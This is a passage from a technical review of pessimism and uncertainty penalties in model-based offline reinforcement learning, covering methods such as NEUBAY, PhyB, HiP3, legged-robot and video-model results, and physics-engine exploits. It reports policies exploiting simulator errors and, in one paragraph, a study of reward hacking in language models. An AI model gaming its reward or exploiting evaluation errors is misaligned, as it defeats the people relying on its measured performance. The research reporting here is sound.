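The results give less support to the other half of the bandit argument, that a policy should test its options and adapt. A policy without memory can respond to the current state but can't remember what it tried. Yet giving NEUBAY such a policy lowered the D4RL locomotion average only to 75.8 and raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. Removing memory did much more harm on AntMaze, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3, and on Hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2.

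NEUBAY does worst on narrow data, which come from one moderately good policy that varies its actions little. Ni and colleagues put 15 of their 33 datasets in this group, and NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of them, compared with 10 of the other 18. On NeoRL, whose data are narrower than D4RL's, NEUBAY averaged 64.7, against 73.3 for VIPO. Across the six AntMaze datasets, it averaged about 29, against 64.9 for LEQ. In the larger mazes, the simulated ant often stayed near the start or ran into a wall.

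Ni and colleagues suspect that their ensemble represents the range of plausible models poorly when the data are narrow, as they are in the slow-walking log. A penalty fixed the poor results on Hopper medium, but at every λ they tried, results on HalfCheetah medium and NeoRL's medium Walker2d dataset stayed below those of the best competing methods.

### Why λ is hard to set

MOPO's proof requires a λ far larger than the values that worked in practice. Copying a value that worked elsewhere doesn't help much either, because the scale of the uncertainty estimates varies between datasets. If the average disagreement is 0.02 on one dataset and 0.2 on another, λ = 1 penalizes typical steps ten times as much on the second. The scale also depends on the uncertainty measure and the number of networks, which is partly why the best λ that Lu and colleagues found for Hopper medium-expert was about 39.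 Ni and colleagues removed this difference in scale by dividing the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, but their best values still ranged from 0 to 5 across datasets because the size of the rewards and the quality of the model also matter.

The remaining option is to train policies with several values of λ and compare them. An offline user can compare them only in the learned model, and that comparison is biased toward small penalties. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a yard, the policy trained with λ = 1 crosses the rubble and has a penalized return of 11, while the policy trained with λ = 2 takes the familiar route and has a penalized return of 9. Choosing the policy with the higher penalized return means crossing the rubble, where the true return is 3, compared with 10 on the familiar route. Comparing the model's returns without the penalty also favors the rubble, by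 a wider margin of 15 to 10.

Most papers avoid this problem by testing the candidates in the real environment. NEUBAY has no λ to tune, but Ni and colleagues used such tests to choose the share of recorded data in training and the learning rate of the policy's memory for each dataset. They reported the best results for NEUBAY and compared them with the best results for other methods. The scores therefore reflect good settings, and a user who has only a dataset should expect lower ones. RAMBO's score, for example, fell by about 3 points when Rigter and colleagues chose its settings offline. Ni and colleagues propose choosing settings by testing policies across the learned ensemble, but that test would miss any error that all the networks share.

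### Let the models' disagreement set the pessimism

A method with one setting that works everywhere would avoid most of this tuning. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, propose such a method, called PhyB. It subtracts nothing from the reward. To value an action, it draws ten networks from a larger pool and asks the critic to value the next state that each one predicts. It then discards the five highest values and takes a weighted average of the rest. Each remaining value qᵢ gets a weight proportional to

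e^(−qᵢ/T)

so lower values count for more. The temperature T (which the paper calls λ, though it isn't a reward penalty) controls how strongly the weights favor the lowest values.

Suppose eight networks predict that a lurching robot will land in a state worth 60, and two predict that it will end up on the floor in a state worth 0. The plain average is 48. PhyB keeps the two zeros and three of the 60s, and at its default temperature of 0.33 it gives almost all the weight to the zeros, so it values the lurch at about 0. If all ten networks value a step of slow walking at close to 60, PhyB's estimate is also close to 60. The amount of pessimism depends on how much the networks disagree about value, so PhyB applies none to the lurch if all ten predict a safe landing.

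PhyB averaged 91.0 across 18 D4RL datasets with the same settings for all of them, ahead of the nine other methods in the comparison. On the 12 locomotion datasets used elsewhere, it averaged 81.7, slightly above NEUBAY's 80.1, which depended on tuning for each dataset. Someone still had to choose PhyB's shared settings, but making one choice for 18 datasets leaves much less room for tuning on the real environment.

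PhyB's sensitivity tests suggest that its default is somewhat too cautious for good data. The method becomes more pessimistic when it draws more networks but still keeps the five lowest values. On the three medium-expert datasets, drawing five networks and keeping all five values gave the best results. Drawing 12 lowered the scores by 7 to 10 points. Changing the temperature to 0.2 or 1.0 changed scores by at most about 5%.

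Lin, Wang and Zheng prove that PhyB's value estimates converge only if the temperature exceeds γ/(2(1−γ)) times the largest difference between the models' values at any state and action. With γ = 0.99, a temperature of 0.33 meets this condition only if the models' values never differ by more than about 0.007, so the proof is unlikely to cover the algorithm they ran.

### Keep several levels of pessimism and choose later

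A user who can collect some real data after offline training doesn't have to fix the level of pessimism in advance. HiP3, from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a pool of policies offline and chooses among them during 100,000 steps of real interaction. Searching for the best λ instead would require a separate round of fine-tuning for each candidate value.

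The motivation is an experiment in which the best level of pessimism depended on the task. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, but the most optimistic policy did best when the researchers changed the physics and the reward.

HiP3 treats predicted return and certainty as separate goals. At each step, certainty is e^(−u/1.5), where u is MOPO's uncertainty measure, so it is 1 when u is 0 and falls toward 0 as u grows. HiP3 searches for policies that can't improve on one goal without doing worse on the other, and it trains each policy toward a different balance of the two.

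Training several policies with different fixed penalties can miss useful compromises between return and certainty, because each policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on return and certainty. With equal weights, the first and last each get 5 and the middle one gets 4. Any other weights raise one of the extremes further, so the middle policy never has the highest weighted sum. In a comparison on four changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1, and a version that trained five policies with fixed weights averaged 62.6.

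Once online, HiP3 tries every policy in the pool on the task and keeps the best ones. At every step, the LinUCB algorithm picks which of these policies acts in the current state, favoring those that have earned high rewards in similar states and those it has rarely tried. Only the policy that acts gets updated. LinUCB learns from the reward of that single step, so it could credit a policy for a fast stride that leads to a fall.

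HiP3 averaged 88.6 across 12 tasks that matched the data and 77.3 across versions with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. MBPO, trained from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. The model-free methods in the main comparison did worse despite their offline training, with best averages of 65.7 and 44.9. Cautious offline training may have left those policies poorly prepared for a changed task, but they also lacked a model, and either or both could explain their lower scores.

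The first tryout uses real interaction beyond the 100,000 steps. Replacing it with a ranking computed from recorded data lowered the average on four changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4, which is encouraging for offline selection. But performance still drops early in fine-tuning, which could cause a real robot to fall.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution before online training can also backfire in language models. They trained a model offline at three levels of conservatism, meaning how closely it had to stay to its original behavior, and then trained it further against a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as conservatism increased. This result concerns errors in a learned reward, not in learned dynamics, and the evidence is thin because it covers only one model family and three settings. They attribute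 the increase to less variety in the conservative models' outputs, but measured variety barely differed between levels, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should increase with conservatism.

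## Does pessimism hold up on real robots and in video-based models?

An uncertainty penalty has worked on two real walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The robots walked when the penalty was moderate, fell or collided with things when it was weak, and barely moved when it was strong. Two independent tests in simulation support parts of this result, but in one, most of the learned models produced no walking policy under the same penalty. Researchers who use video-prediction models for robot arms mostly counter exploitation in other ways, such as keeping rollouts short or refitting the model to new data.

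### Two seconds of imagined walking

The ensemble in Singh's calibration tests is RWM-U, from a paper by Li, Krause and Hutter (revised January 2026). They used it to train policies for the ANYmal D robot from recorded data alone, with a method they call MOPO-PPO. Unlike MOPO's model, RWM-U has a memory. Its recurrent network takes in the last 32 states and actions (0.64 seconds), and five small networks, called heads, each use the output to predict the next state. The state is 45 numbers that describe the body's motion and tilt and each joint's angle, speed and torque.

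Rollouts in MOPO-PPO last 100 steps, or two seconds, compared with at most five steps in the original MOPO. To stay accurate for that long, RWM-U trains on eight consecutive steps of its own predictions, so it learns to predict from inputs that already contain small errors. Singh (2026) tested this choice in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* with rebuilt models, holding out each of ten recorded episodes in turn. After 368 steps, models trained only on recorded states had 5.9 times the error of models trained on their own predictions. They were slightly more accurate one step ahead, so the usual check of one-step error would have favored the models that were worse over long rollouts.

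Such models can still make large errors over two seconds. Singh's better models misplaced the robot by 0.51 meters while it traveled 1.5 meters, which was worse than the 0.45-meter error from assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity. However, Singh's models had only about 0.13% as much training data as the original.

MOPO-PPO uses MOPO's penalized reward, with the heads' disagreement as the uncertainty. Li, Krause and Hutter's paper defines disagreement as the variance of the heads' predictions, but Singh found that the released code uses the standard deviation, and the first author confirmed that the standard deviation was intended. If someone copies λ but uses the variance, a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a variance of 0.01, and the penalty is ten times smaller.

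The policy trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from the current policy's rollouts and limits how much each update can change it. MOPO uses SAC, but Li, Krause and Hutter argue that SAC's critic networks are hard to keep stable on legged robots.

In their rollouts on ANYmal D, disagreement rose with prediction error, which fits the rank correlation of 0.90 that Singh measured. But Singh's finding that the spread is far too small may not fully apply here, because during policy training the released code carries forward one head's prediction in each imagined environment instead of the average. Singh did not measure the spread in that case.

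### Too little, enough and too much

Li, Krause and Hutter trained policies with several values of λ for both robots and ran them on the hardware:

| λ | During training in the model | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | High reward | Unstable gait, collisions or falls |
| 1.0 | Reward rises steadily while disagreement stays under control | Stable walking |
| 2.0 | Policy stays where disagreement is low | Stands still or makes small, ineffective movements |

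Their tests in simulation showed the same pattern. Values of λ up to 0.5 led to exploitation and values of 2.0 or more led to excessive caution, so the useful range is at most a factor of four wide. They describe the behavior on hardware in words and videos, without success rates for each λ, so it isn't clear how sharply performance drops on either side of 1.0.

At λ = 0.2, the policy was exploiting errors in the learned dynamics, and a larger penalty stopped it. The high figure was reward that the policy collected inside the model, so a critic's overestimate can't account for it. This matters to the dispute about what penalties fix, because Sims and colleagues showed that short rollouts can inflate a critic's values even when the model is perfect. Critic errors could still have added to the problem, since PPO also relies on a critic where a rollout ends.

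How much the penalty matters depends on the task. Li, Krause and Hutter also compared methods in simulation on a reaching task for a Franka arm and on walking tasks for the two robots. Methods without a penalty did reasonably well at reaching when the data covered the task, but their walking policies collided and fell. An arm can usually correct a slightly misjudged movement, but a legged robot may fall before it can recover.

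### Why more real data made the policy worse

For ANYmal D, Li, Krause and Hutter also varied the share of training data that came from the real robot. The table gives normalized performance on hardware:

| Training data or policy | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
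| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Model-free policy trained in a tuned physics engine | 0.88 |

The best mixture beat the policy that collected its data by a wide margin, but it beat the model-free policy by only 0.03, which is no larger than the uncertainty in its own score.

Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the drop after 200,000 real transitions to a lack of variety in the data. Real data should describe the real robot best, but a robot walking under supervision seldom falls, so its data lack the risky moments a model needs to learn what a fall looks like. The log of slow walking has the same gap. The simulated data came from a policy in training, at stages from clumsy to competent, and falls in simulation do no damage.

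The experiment can't confirm that explanation because the total was fixed at a million transitions, so each added real transition replaced a simulated one. The loss of simulated data could have caused the worse results by itself. Li, Krause and Hutter also describe collecting only about an hour of real data, or 200,000 transitions, which doesn't account for the two larger amounts in the table.

These policies therefore trained without a physics engine but still relied on data from one, and even the best policy learned mainly from simulated transitions. Its success shows that a penalized model can turn existing data into a better policy for real hardware, but not that a log from a real robot would have been enough.

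### Independent tests of the method

Li, Krause and Hutter did not release their dataset or offline training code, so Zymla, Thiele and Pitz rebuilt both for *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Their main aim was to reduce the computation needed to train the model. They end each training rollout once the heads' predictions differ too much, so rollouts start short and lengthen as the model improves. They truncate rollouts while training the model, whereas MOReL and Infoprop do so while training the policy. On a simulated ANYmal D, the resulting model was as accurate as one trained with fixed 32-step rollouts, but training took 72% fewer rollout steps.

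Zymla and colleagues then reproduced MOPO-PPO in simulation. Without a penalty, the policy collected more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. As λ rose, the gap between its reward in the model and in the simulator shrank, as Li, Krause and Hutter had found. That supports the claim that the penalty limits exploitation, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a better policy, since the model has almost nothing to overestimate when a robot stands still.

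The adaptively trained models had about 9% less error over 160 steps than the fixed-length ones, but again the more accurate models didn't yield clearly better policies. This comparison is between two ways of training the model, so it isn't evidence against the penalty.

Singh also tested which learned models produce a policy that walks. Singh built a MuJoCo version of ANYmal D by hand, used the released training code to train policies inside 33 learned models, and scored how well each policy followed commands to walk and turn. The policy that Li, Krause and Hutter released scores 0.942, and standing still scores 0.069.

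Walking policies came only from the released model, its two most lightly compressed copies, and a few copies that Singh had trained very briefly on new data from MuJoCo. As few as 20 further training steps could stop the released model from producing a walking policy. All 18 of the copies with further training predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Every model that Singh trained from scratch produced a policy that fell or stood still.

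The penalty itself caused some of these failures, because a λ that works for one model of a robot can be too large for another model of the same robot. In models whose heads disagreed more than the released model's, the same λ led policies to end their imagined episodes at once. For example, if walking earns a reward of 1 per step and the penalty is 0.3, each step is worth 0.7, and a 100-step rollout with γ = 0.99 is worth about 44. If another model's heads disagree five times as much, the penalty is 1.5, each step is worth −0.5, and the same rollout is worth about −32. A policy that falls immediately then scores higher, because it gets close to 0.

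This audit can't show how often the method would fail when applied competently. Singh worked mostly on a 2017 laptop, and the recording that Li, Krause and Hutter released is 200 seconds of steady trotting with no falls. Models trained on so little data might have failed under any penalty. Zymla and colleagues found that even the released model predicted their recordings no better than a constant guess of the average state. Their recordings were much more varied, ranging from random movement to skilled walking.

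Singh found one promising check, which was to run the released policy inside each model and measure how well it did. These scores ranked the models well by the quality of the policies they later produced. But the check requires a good policy, which an engineer with a new robot doesn't have.

### Learning to race in 11 minutes

In the second success on hardware, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026, *Learning to Race in Minutes*) truncated rollouts instead of using a penalty, and they kept collecting data. They taught the Mini Wheelbot, a small robot that balances on one wheel, to drive around a track as fast as possible. They used Infoprop, which ends a rollout when disagreement among the networks has corrupted it too much. The policy set the motor torques directly and trained without a physics engine.

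The first minute of data came from a person steering the robot by joystick through a model-predictive controller, which plans ahead with a hand-written model. After that, the policy drove, and a computing cluster used the new data to improve it. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and performed best after 11. By then it averaged 0.5 meters per second, compared with 0.15 for the controller, and completed more than three times as many laps.

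Its top speed of 0.97 meters per second was almost three times the controller's. It took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, whereas the controller used gyroscopic effects to turn the robot. Slipping is hard to model from first principles, and the joystick data probably contained little of it, but the robot collected more with each faster attempt.

Subhasish and colleagues report a single training run and don't compare it with one without truncation, so the result doesn't show how much truncation contributed. The controller was also a weak baseline, since nobody had designed a controller for racing this robot. The run does show that a learned model can be good enough to train a fast policy for an unstable real robot within minutes.

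Collecting data like this means letting a robot fail. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a safer variant, Dyna-SAuR, which trains a second policy as a filter. The filter replaces a dangerous action with the closest one that, according to the model, keeps the robot away from both failures and states where the model is uncertain. As data accumulate, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter intervenes less. Dyna-SAuR cut failures about 100-fold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

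### A grasp that succeeds only on video

Many robot arms now run *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers first train these policies to copy demonstrations and may then improve them with reinforcement learning. Several groups run this second stage inside a video-generating model to avoid thousands of attempts on a real arm. The model generates the next frames from the latest frames and the planned movements, and a separate classifier judges from the generated frames whether the task has succeeded.

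Suppose a gripper closes a centimeter to one side of a banana. In most of the recorded video, a banana rose with the gripper when it closed nearby, so the model generates video of the banana rising here too. The classifier reports success, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the misplaced grasp. On the real arm, the gripper misses the banana. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a real case of such a mismatch and call these errors *hallucinations*, meaning video that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

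Jiang and colleagues' training curves show the exploitation building up. The policy's success rate could keep climbing in the video model while lagging behind in the actual test environment. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several imagined attempts at a task and reinforces the actions from the better ones. GRPO has no critic, so the gap must come from the video model or the classifier that evaluates the video, rather than from inflated value estimates.

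WoVR has safeguards at several points:

- The video model always sees the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, which stops the scene from drifting. During training, the recent frames also contain some noise, so the model learns to tolerate flaws in its own output.
- Some rollouts start just before the point at which the policy tends to fail, such as the moment before a grasp. The model then has to predict only a short stretch before the outcome is decided.
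- After a first round of policy training, the improved policy collects new data in the actual environment, and the video model trains on them too.

None of these is an uncertainty penalty, because none lowers the reward where the model may be wrong. Starting near the hard part of a task most resembles MBPO's short rollouts from recorded states, and refitting the model is a slower version of MBPO's data collection.

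The table gives success rates in percent. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of household tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains the policy in a video model but lacks these safeguards.

| Method | LIBERO, one demonstration per task | LIBERO, all demonstrations | Real Franka arm | Real Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 88.1 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 92.4 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
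| WoVR | 69.5 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

On LIBERO, all the reinforcement learning methods had 2,500 trajectories from the actual environment for each group of ten tasks. GRPO used them directly, without a video model, and reached a success rate of only 44.6% in the harder setting. On the Franka arm, which picked up a banana, put bread in a toaster and opened a drawer, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90. On the less precise Piper arm, whose tasks included folding a towel, successes rose from 14 to 26.

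Most of the gain seems to come from the video model itself. On two of LIBERO's task groups, imitation alone averaged 50.0%, while WoVR reached 75.8% with a model trained on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and never refitted. Adding 1,000 trajectories helped more when they came from the improved policy (82.5%) than from the original one (77.5%). The full method scored 79.7% without the rollouts that start near failures.

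*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses no uncertainty penalty. From each recorded starting point, its policy acts for at most two consecutive blocks of imagined movement, because generated video gets worse as it goes on. That is too short to finish a task, so a second network estimates how much progress each imagined frame represents. This network learns from recorded failures as well as successes, since measuring progress alone tends to miss small mistakes such as a slightly loose grip. On real robots that sorted bricks from a moving conveyor, packed a backpack and closed a box, *RISE* raised success rates by 35 to 45 percentage points over earlier methods.

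### Scoring hallucinations

Penalties based on disagreement face two obstacles in video-based models. An ensemble of video models with billions of parameters would take several times the computing power of a single model. Berger and colleagues also found that in models with latent states, disagreement can fall while the error keeps growing. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces disagreement with a network trained to recognize bad predictions.

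To get training examples, they run the video model on recorded actions and compare each eight-frame clip with what the camera really saw. The comparison covers visual content, depth, motion and image quality, and it yields a *hallucination score* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions, the current frame and the first frame of the episode. It can then score imagined clips for which no real video exists. During policy training, the reward R becomes

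R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

where H is the predicted score and α sets the strength of the penalty.

This is an uncertainty penalty, but it differs from MOPO's. It is trained on the model's actual errors, so it could catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble would make. It also scales the reward instead of subtracting from it. With α = 0.3, even the worst clip keeps 70% of its reward, and the reward never becomes negative, so a policy gains nothing by ending an episode early, as some did in Singh's tests. But scaling has no effect on a badly hallucinated clip that earns no reward.

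GRPO also changes the effect of α, because it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight imagined attempts all succeed, four with a hallucination score of 0.1 and four with 0.3. Without the penalty, all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. With any positive α, the first four get an adjusted score of about +0.94 and the others about −0.94, because α cancels out. The size of α therefore matters only in groups whose original rewards differ. When every attempt succeeds, even tiny differences in the hallucination score determine what the policy learns.

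The score looks reliable on familiar data. People labeled 50 clips, 18 of which contained hallucinations, and the network ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate correct physics. But the network was trained on recorded actions, so its scores, like an ensemble's, could be wrong for the unusual movements that a policy finds while exploiting the model.

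Chen and colleagues trained policies with and without the penalty on three groups of LIBERO tasks, using a video model that was built like WoVR's and never refitted. The average success rate was 60.9% without the penalty and 63.7% with it at α = 0.3. Success rose by 8.0 points in one group and 2.6 in another, but fell by 2.4 in the third. With α = 1, the third group instead gained 2.2 points, so the best penalty strength again depended on the task.

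The average gain is small compared with how much results for the same method differ between laboratories. On LIBERO's object-handling tasks, Jiang and colleagues report a 76.2% success rate for WoVR without refitting, while Chen and colleagues' version scored 49.6% after 200 training steps. The hardware evidence is weaker still. In 40 attempts per method at putting a tissue in a box and hanging headphones on a stand, a G1 robot succeeded 32 times with HaWMPO, 29 with WoVR and 27 with imitation alone. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

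## How are physics engines made conservative by hand, and how does that differ?

Engineers make a physics engine conservative by limiting what a policy can gain from the engine's errors, for example by capping the speed at which overlapping bodies separate. These limits apply in every state and stay fixed until an engineer changes them, whereas an uncertainty penalty varies from state to state and shrinks as the model gets more data. The penalty does little to stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors, because a model trained on enough simulated data reproduces those errors and the networks in its ensemble make similar predictions.

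### Where a physics engine's errors come from

A physics engine advances in small time steps. At each step it

1. finds where bodies touch or overlap,
2. calculates the contact and friction forces that keep them from moving further into each other, and
3. updates every velocity and position.

With a time step of h seconds, the usual update is

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

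If an engine takes 60 steps per second, a foot coming down at 2 meters per second moves 3.3 centimeters per step. It can therefore be 3 centimeters inside the floor before the engine detects contact.

Finite time steps can also create energy. In a simpler method, explicit Euler, the position update uses the old velocity. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

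1 + (hω)²

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. At 60 steps per second, a slow bounce with ω = 2 gains about 7% in a second. With ω = 20, or about three bounces per second, the energy grows more than 500-fold. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler, but as MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter explains, better methods can also add energy in some cases, such as a lopsided object that spins fast.

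The contact forces are approximate too. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and separates them with a damped spring. If a_free is the upward acceleration that a foot would have without the floor, its actual acceleration is roughly

a = d × (k × depth − b × v) + (1 − d) × a_free

where v is the foot's upward velocity, k and b set the spring's stiffness and damping, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how firmly the engine enforces the contact. With d = 0.9 and k = 2,500, a foot at rest sinks about 0.4 millimeters under gravity. If a motor presses it down with ten times that acceleration, it sinks about 4 millimeters.

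MuJoCo's developers don't regard this softness as a flaw, because real materials deform and robots usually have soft feet. But the engine assumes that every surface recovers its shape before the next contact, which a slow-recovering foam pad wouldn't do.

The forces at different contacts and joints depend on each other, so the engine finds them by repeated approximation and usually stops early. PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, makes four passes for positions and one for velocities by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*. For typical robots, MuJoCo's developers found ten passes of a common method practically indistinguishable from the exact solution, so this error is often small. A cruder one can occur in large simulations on graphics processors, where PhysX may drop contacts altogether if its memory buffers are too small, as Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* warns. (Isaac Lab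 is a robot-learning toolkit that can run on PhysX.)

Simulated motors are also simpler than real ones. In MuJoCo's standard model, a motor's force is a linear function of the command and the joint's position and speed. NVIDIA points out that real motors with high gear ratios add a lot of inertia at the joint, often more than the rest of the robot does. This added inertia is the rotor's inertia times the square of the gear ratio. With a rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² and a ratio of 50, it is 0.25 kg·m², while a half-kilogram lower leg might have 0.02. An engine that leaves out the rotor would give the leg 13.5 times the correct acceleration for a given torque, and a policy could learn to rely on leg swings that the real motor can't produce.

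### Simulated creatures that exploited these errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve virtual creatures and controllers. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the designs that score best, varies them at random and repeats. It needs no gradient, but like policy training, it favors any simulator error that raises the score.

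Karl Sims evolved creatures to swim in a simulator that used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary motion. Some of them twitched small body parts so fast that the errors built up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Fast twitching would have an advantage under the energy formula because the error grows with the square of the frequency. When Sims selected for jumping instead, the creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

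Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the bottom cells passed into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed them back out supplied free energy, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

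In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that penalized large forces. The winning programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. They got perfect scores almost immediately, though the landings would have been disastrous.

Fixing one error in a physics model doesn't rule out others. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had carefully checked. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed the model to forbid this, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

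These stories show that hand-written physics is open to the same kind of exploitation as a learned model. We can't infer from them how common such exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions partly for being surprising.

### Settings that limit the errors

Most of NVIDIA's advice on these settings is about keeping simulations stable, not about stopping exploits. The two aims overlap, because an unstable contact often adds energy that a policy can use. These are the main settings:

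- Shorter time steps reduce how far a body can sink before the engine detects the contact. At 240 steps per second instead of 60, the foot from the earlier example sinks at most 0.8 centimeters.
- More solver iterations leave less overlap between bodies, so a policy gains less by pressing them together. Isaac Lab's example for a task with many contacts keeps the number of position passes between 8 and 64.
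- A cap on push-out speed keeps the engine from flinging overlapping bodies apart. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* recommends it because PhysX tries to remove an overlap in a single time step, which can create large velocities.
- Torque limits prevent a policy from using forces that the real motor can't produce. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* suggests taking them from the motor's specification.
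- Joint speed limits block very fast limb movements, for which the time step may be too coarse. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 300 degrees per second for rotating joints early in reinforcement learning, when policies tend to move violently.
- Lower friction keeps a policy from relying on more grip than the real floor provides. Cutting the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the fastest possible horizontal acceleration on flat ground from 7.8 to 4.9 meters per second squared.

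Lower friction isn't among the recommendations in NVIDIA's stability guide, and it isn't the cautious choice for every movement. A policy trained on a slippery floor could learn to slide its feet, which might catch on a real floor and trip the robot.

Other limits can also be too strict. PhysX used to cap rotation at 7 radians per second by default, or about one turn per second. With that cap, a robot on wheels with a 5-centimeter radius couldn't go faster than 0.35 meters per second. NVIDIA acknowledges that the cap could look unrealistic, and PhysX 4.0 raised it to 100 radians per second.

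Some engines now apply a limit of this kind automatically. In September 2026, MuJoCo added a way of advancing the simulation that replaces any contact spring too stiff for the time step with the stiffest one that won't make the bodies rebound. This protection, which users can turn off, adds damping, so contacts absorb more energy than the engineer specified.

### A foot that sinks into the floor

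Suppose a robot is learning to hop, and its reward is the upward speed of its foot just after each landing. The policy discovers that a hard stamp drives the foot 3 centimeters into the simulated floor. At 60 steps per second, removing that overlap in one step takes an upward speed of

0.03 × 60 = 1.8 meters per second

which is enough to throw the foot about 17 centimeters into the air. On a real, firm floor it would just stop.

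To limit the energy added by pushing the foot out of the floor, PhysX uses one velocity for the push and carries another, calculated without the correction, into the next step. Some of the added energy can still remain, and NVIDIA suggests extra velocity passes to reduce it. Here we assume the worst case, in which the foot keeps all of its push-out speed.

A cap of 0.5 meters per second lowers the reward for a stamp from 1.8 to 0.5 and cuts the foot's energy to 8% of what it was. The foot now takes 0.06 seconds to leave the floor instead of a single step. But if the reward for an ordinary landing is 0.3, the stamp's reward is still higher. The cap must be below 0.3 meters per second to remove the incentive, and at 0.2 the foot stays in the floor for 0.15 seconds. The game engine Unity has the same setting. According to its documentation page *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, very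 large values can cause instability, while values that are too small can leave bodies overlapping.

An engineer who hasn't seen the stamp has little reason to choose such a low cap. *Simulation Tuning*, an online copy of the guide to NVIDIA's older Isaac Gym simulator, gives the default as 100 meters per second in one place and 5 in another, both too high to affect a push of 1.8.

The cap is still needed with a shorter time step. At 240 steps per second, the foot coming down at 2 meters per second sinks only 0.8 centimeters, but the engine has a quarter of the time to remove the overlap, so the push-out speed can still reach 2 meters per second. If the engineer switches to the shorter step while the foot is already 3 centimeters deep, the required speed is 7.2 meters per second. NVIDIA warns that overlapping objects can fly apart after such a change.

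If the policy instead trains in a learned model, with a penalty of λ = 2 times the ensemble disagreement, the result depends on where the model's training data came from.

If the data are a real robot's log of gentle landings, the model has no data on hard stamps. Five networks might predict upward speeds of 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1 meters per second after one. If the data come from the uncapped physics engine and include many stamps, the networks might predict 1.79, 1.80, 1.80, 1.80 and 1.81. With the cap in place when the engine generates the data, they would all predict about 0.5. The penalized rewards are then:

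| Data on hard stamps | Average prediction | Disagreement | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.53 |
| Simulated without a cap | 1.8 | 0.006 | 1.79 |
| Simulated with a cap of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.49 |

The penalty steers the policy away from the stamp when the model has no data on it. When the model is trained on uncapped simulator data, the penalty removes less than 1% of the false reward. The networks' predictions match their data, since a hard stamp does launch the foot at 1.8 meters per second in that simulator.

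If η_sim is a policy's return in the physics engine, the total overestimate splits into two parts:

η̂ − η = (η̂ − η_sim) + (η_sim − η)

Ensemble disagreement can indicate only the first part of the error, the difference between the learned model and the engine. The second part is the difference between the engine and reality, which a model can't learn from the engine's output alone. Training on more simulated stamps would only make the ensemble's members agree more closely on the false launch.

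Adding real data helps only if the real robot also stamps. Suppose 80% of the recorded stamps are simulated and launch the foot at 1.8 meters per second, while the other 20% are real and end with the foot at rest. If the networks' inputs don't identify the source, they will all predict an average of 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Because their predictions match, a disagreement penalty stays near zero. A penalty on the predicted standard deviation, like MOPO's, would cut the reward to zero at λ = 2. But an operator who wants to protect the robot will avoid hard stamps, leaving only simulated data on them.

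An engineer who uses simulated data for a real robot should cap the push-out speed before generating the data, because a disagreement penalty won't remove the error later.

### How the two kinds of caution compare

| | Hand-tuned settings | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what finds the weak spot | An engineer, often after a policy has exploited it | An ensemble trained on the data |
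| Where caution applies | The same limits in every state | More where the networks disagree |
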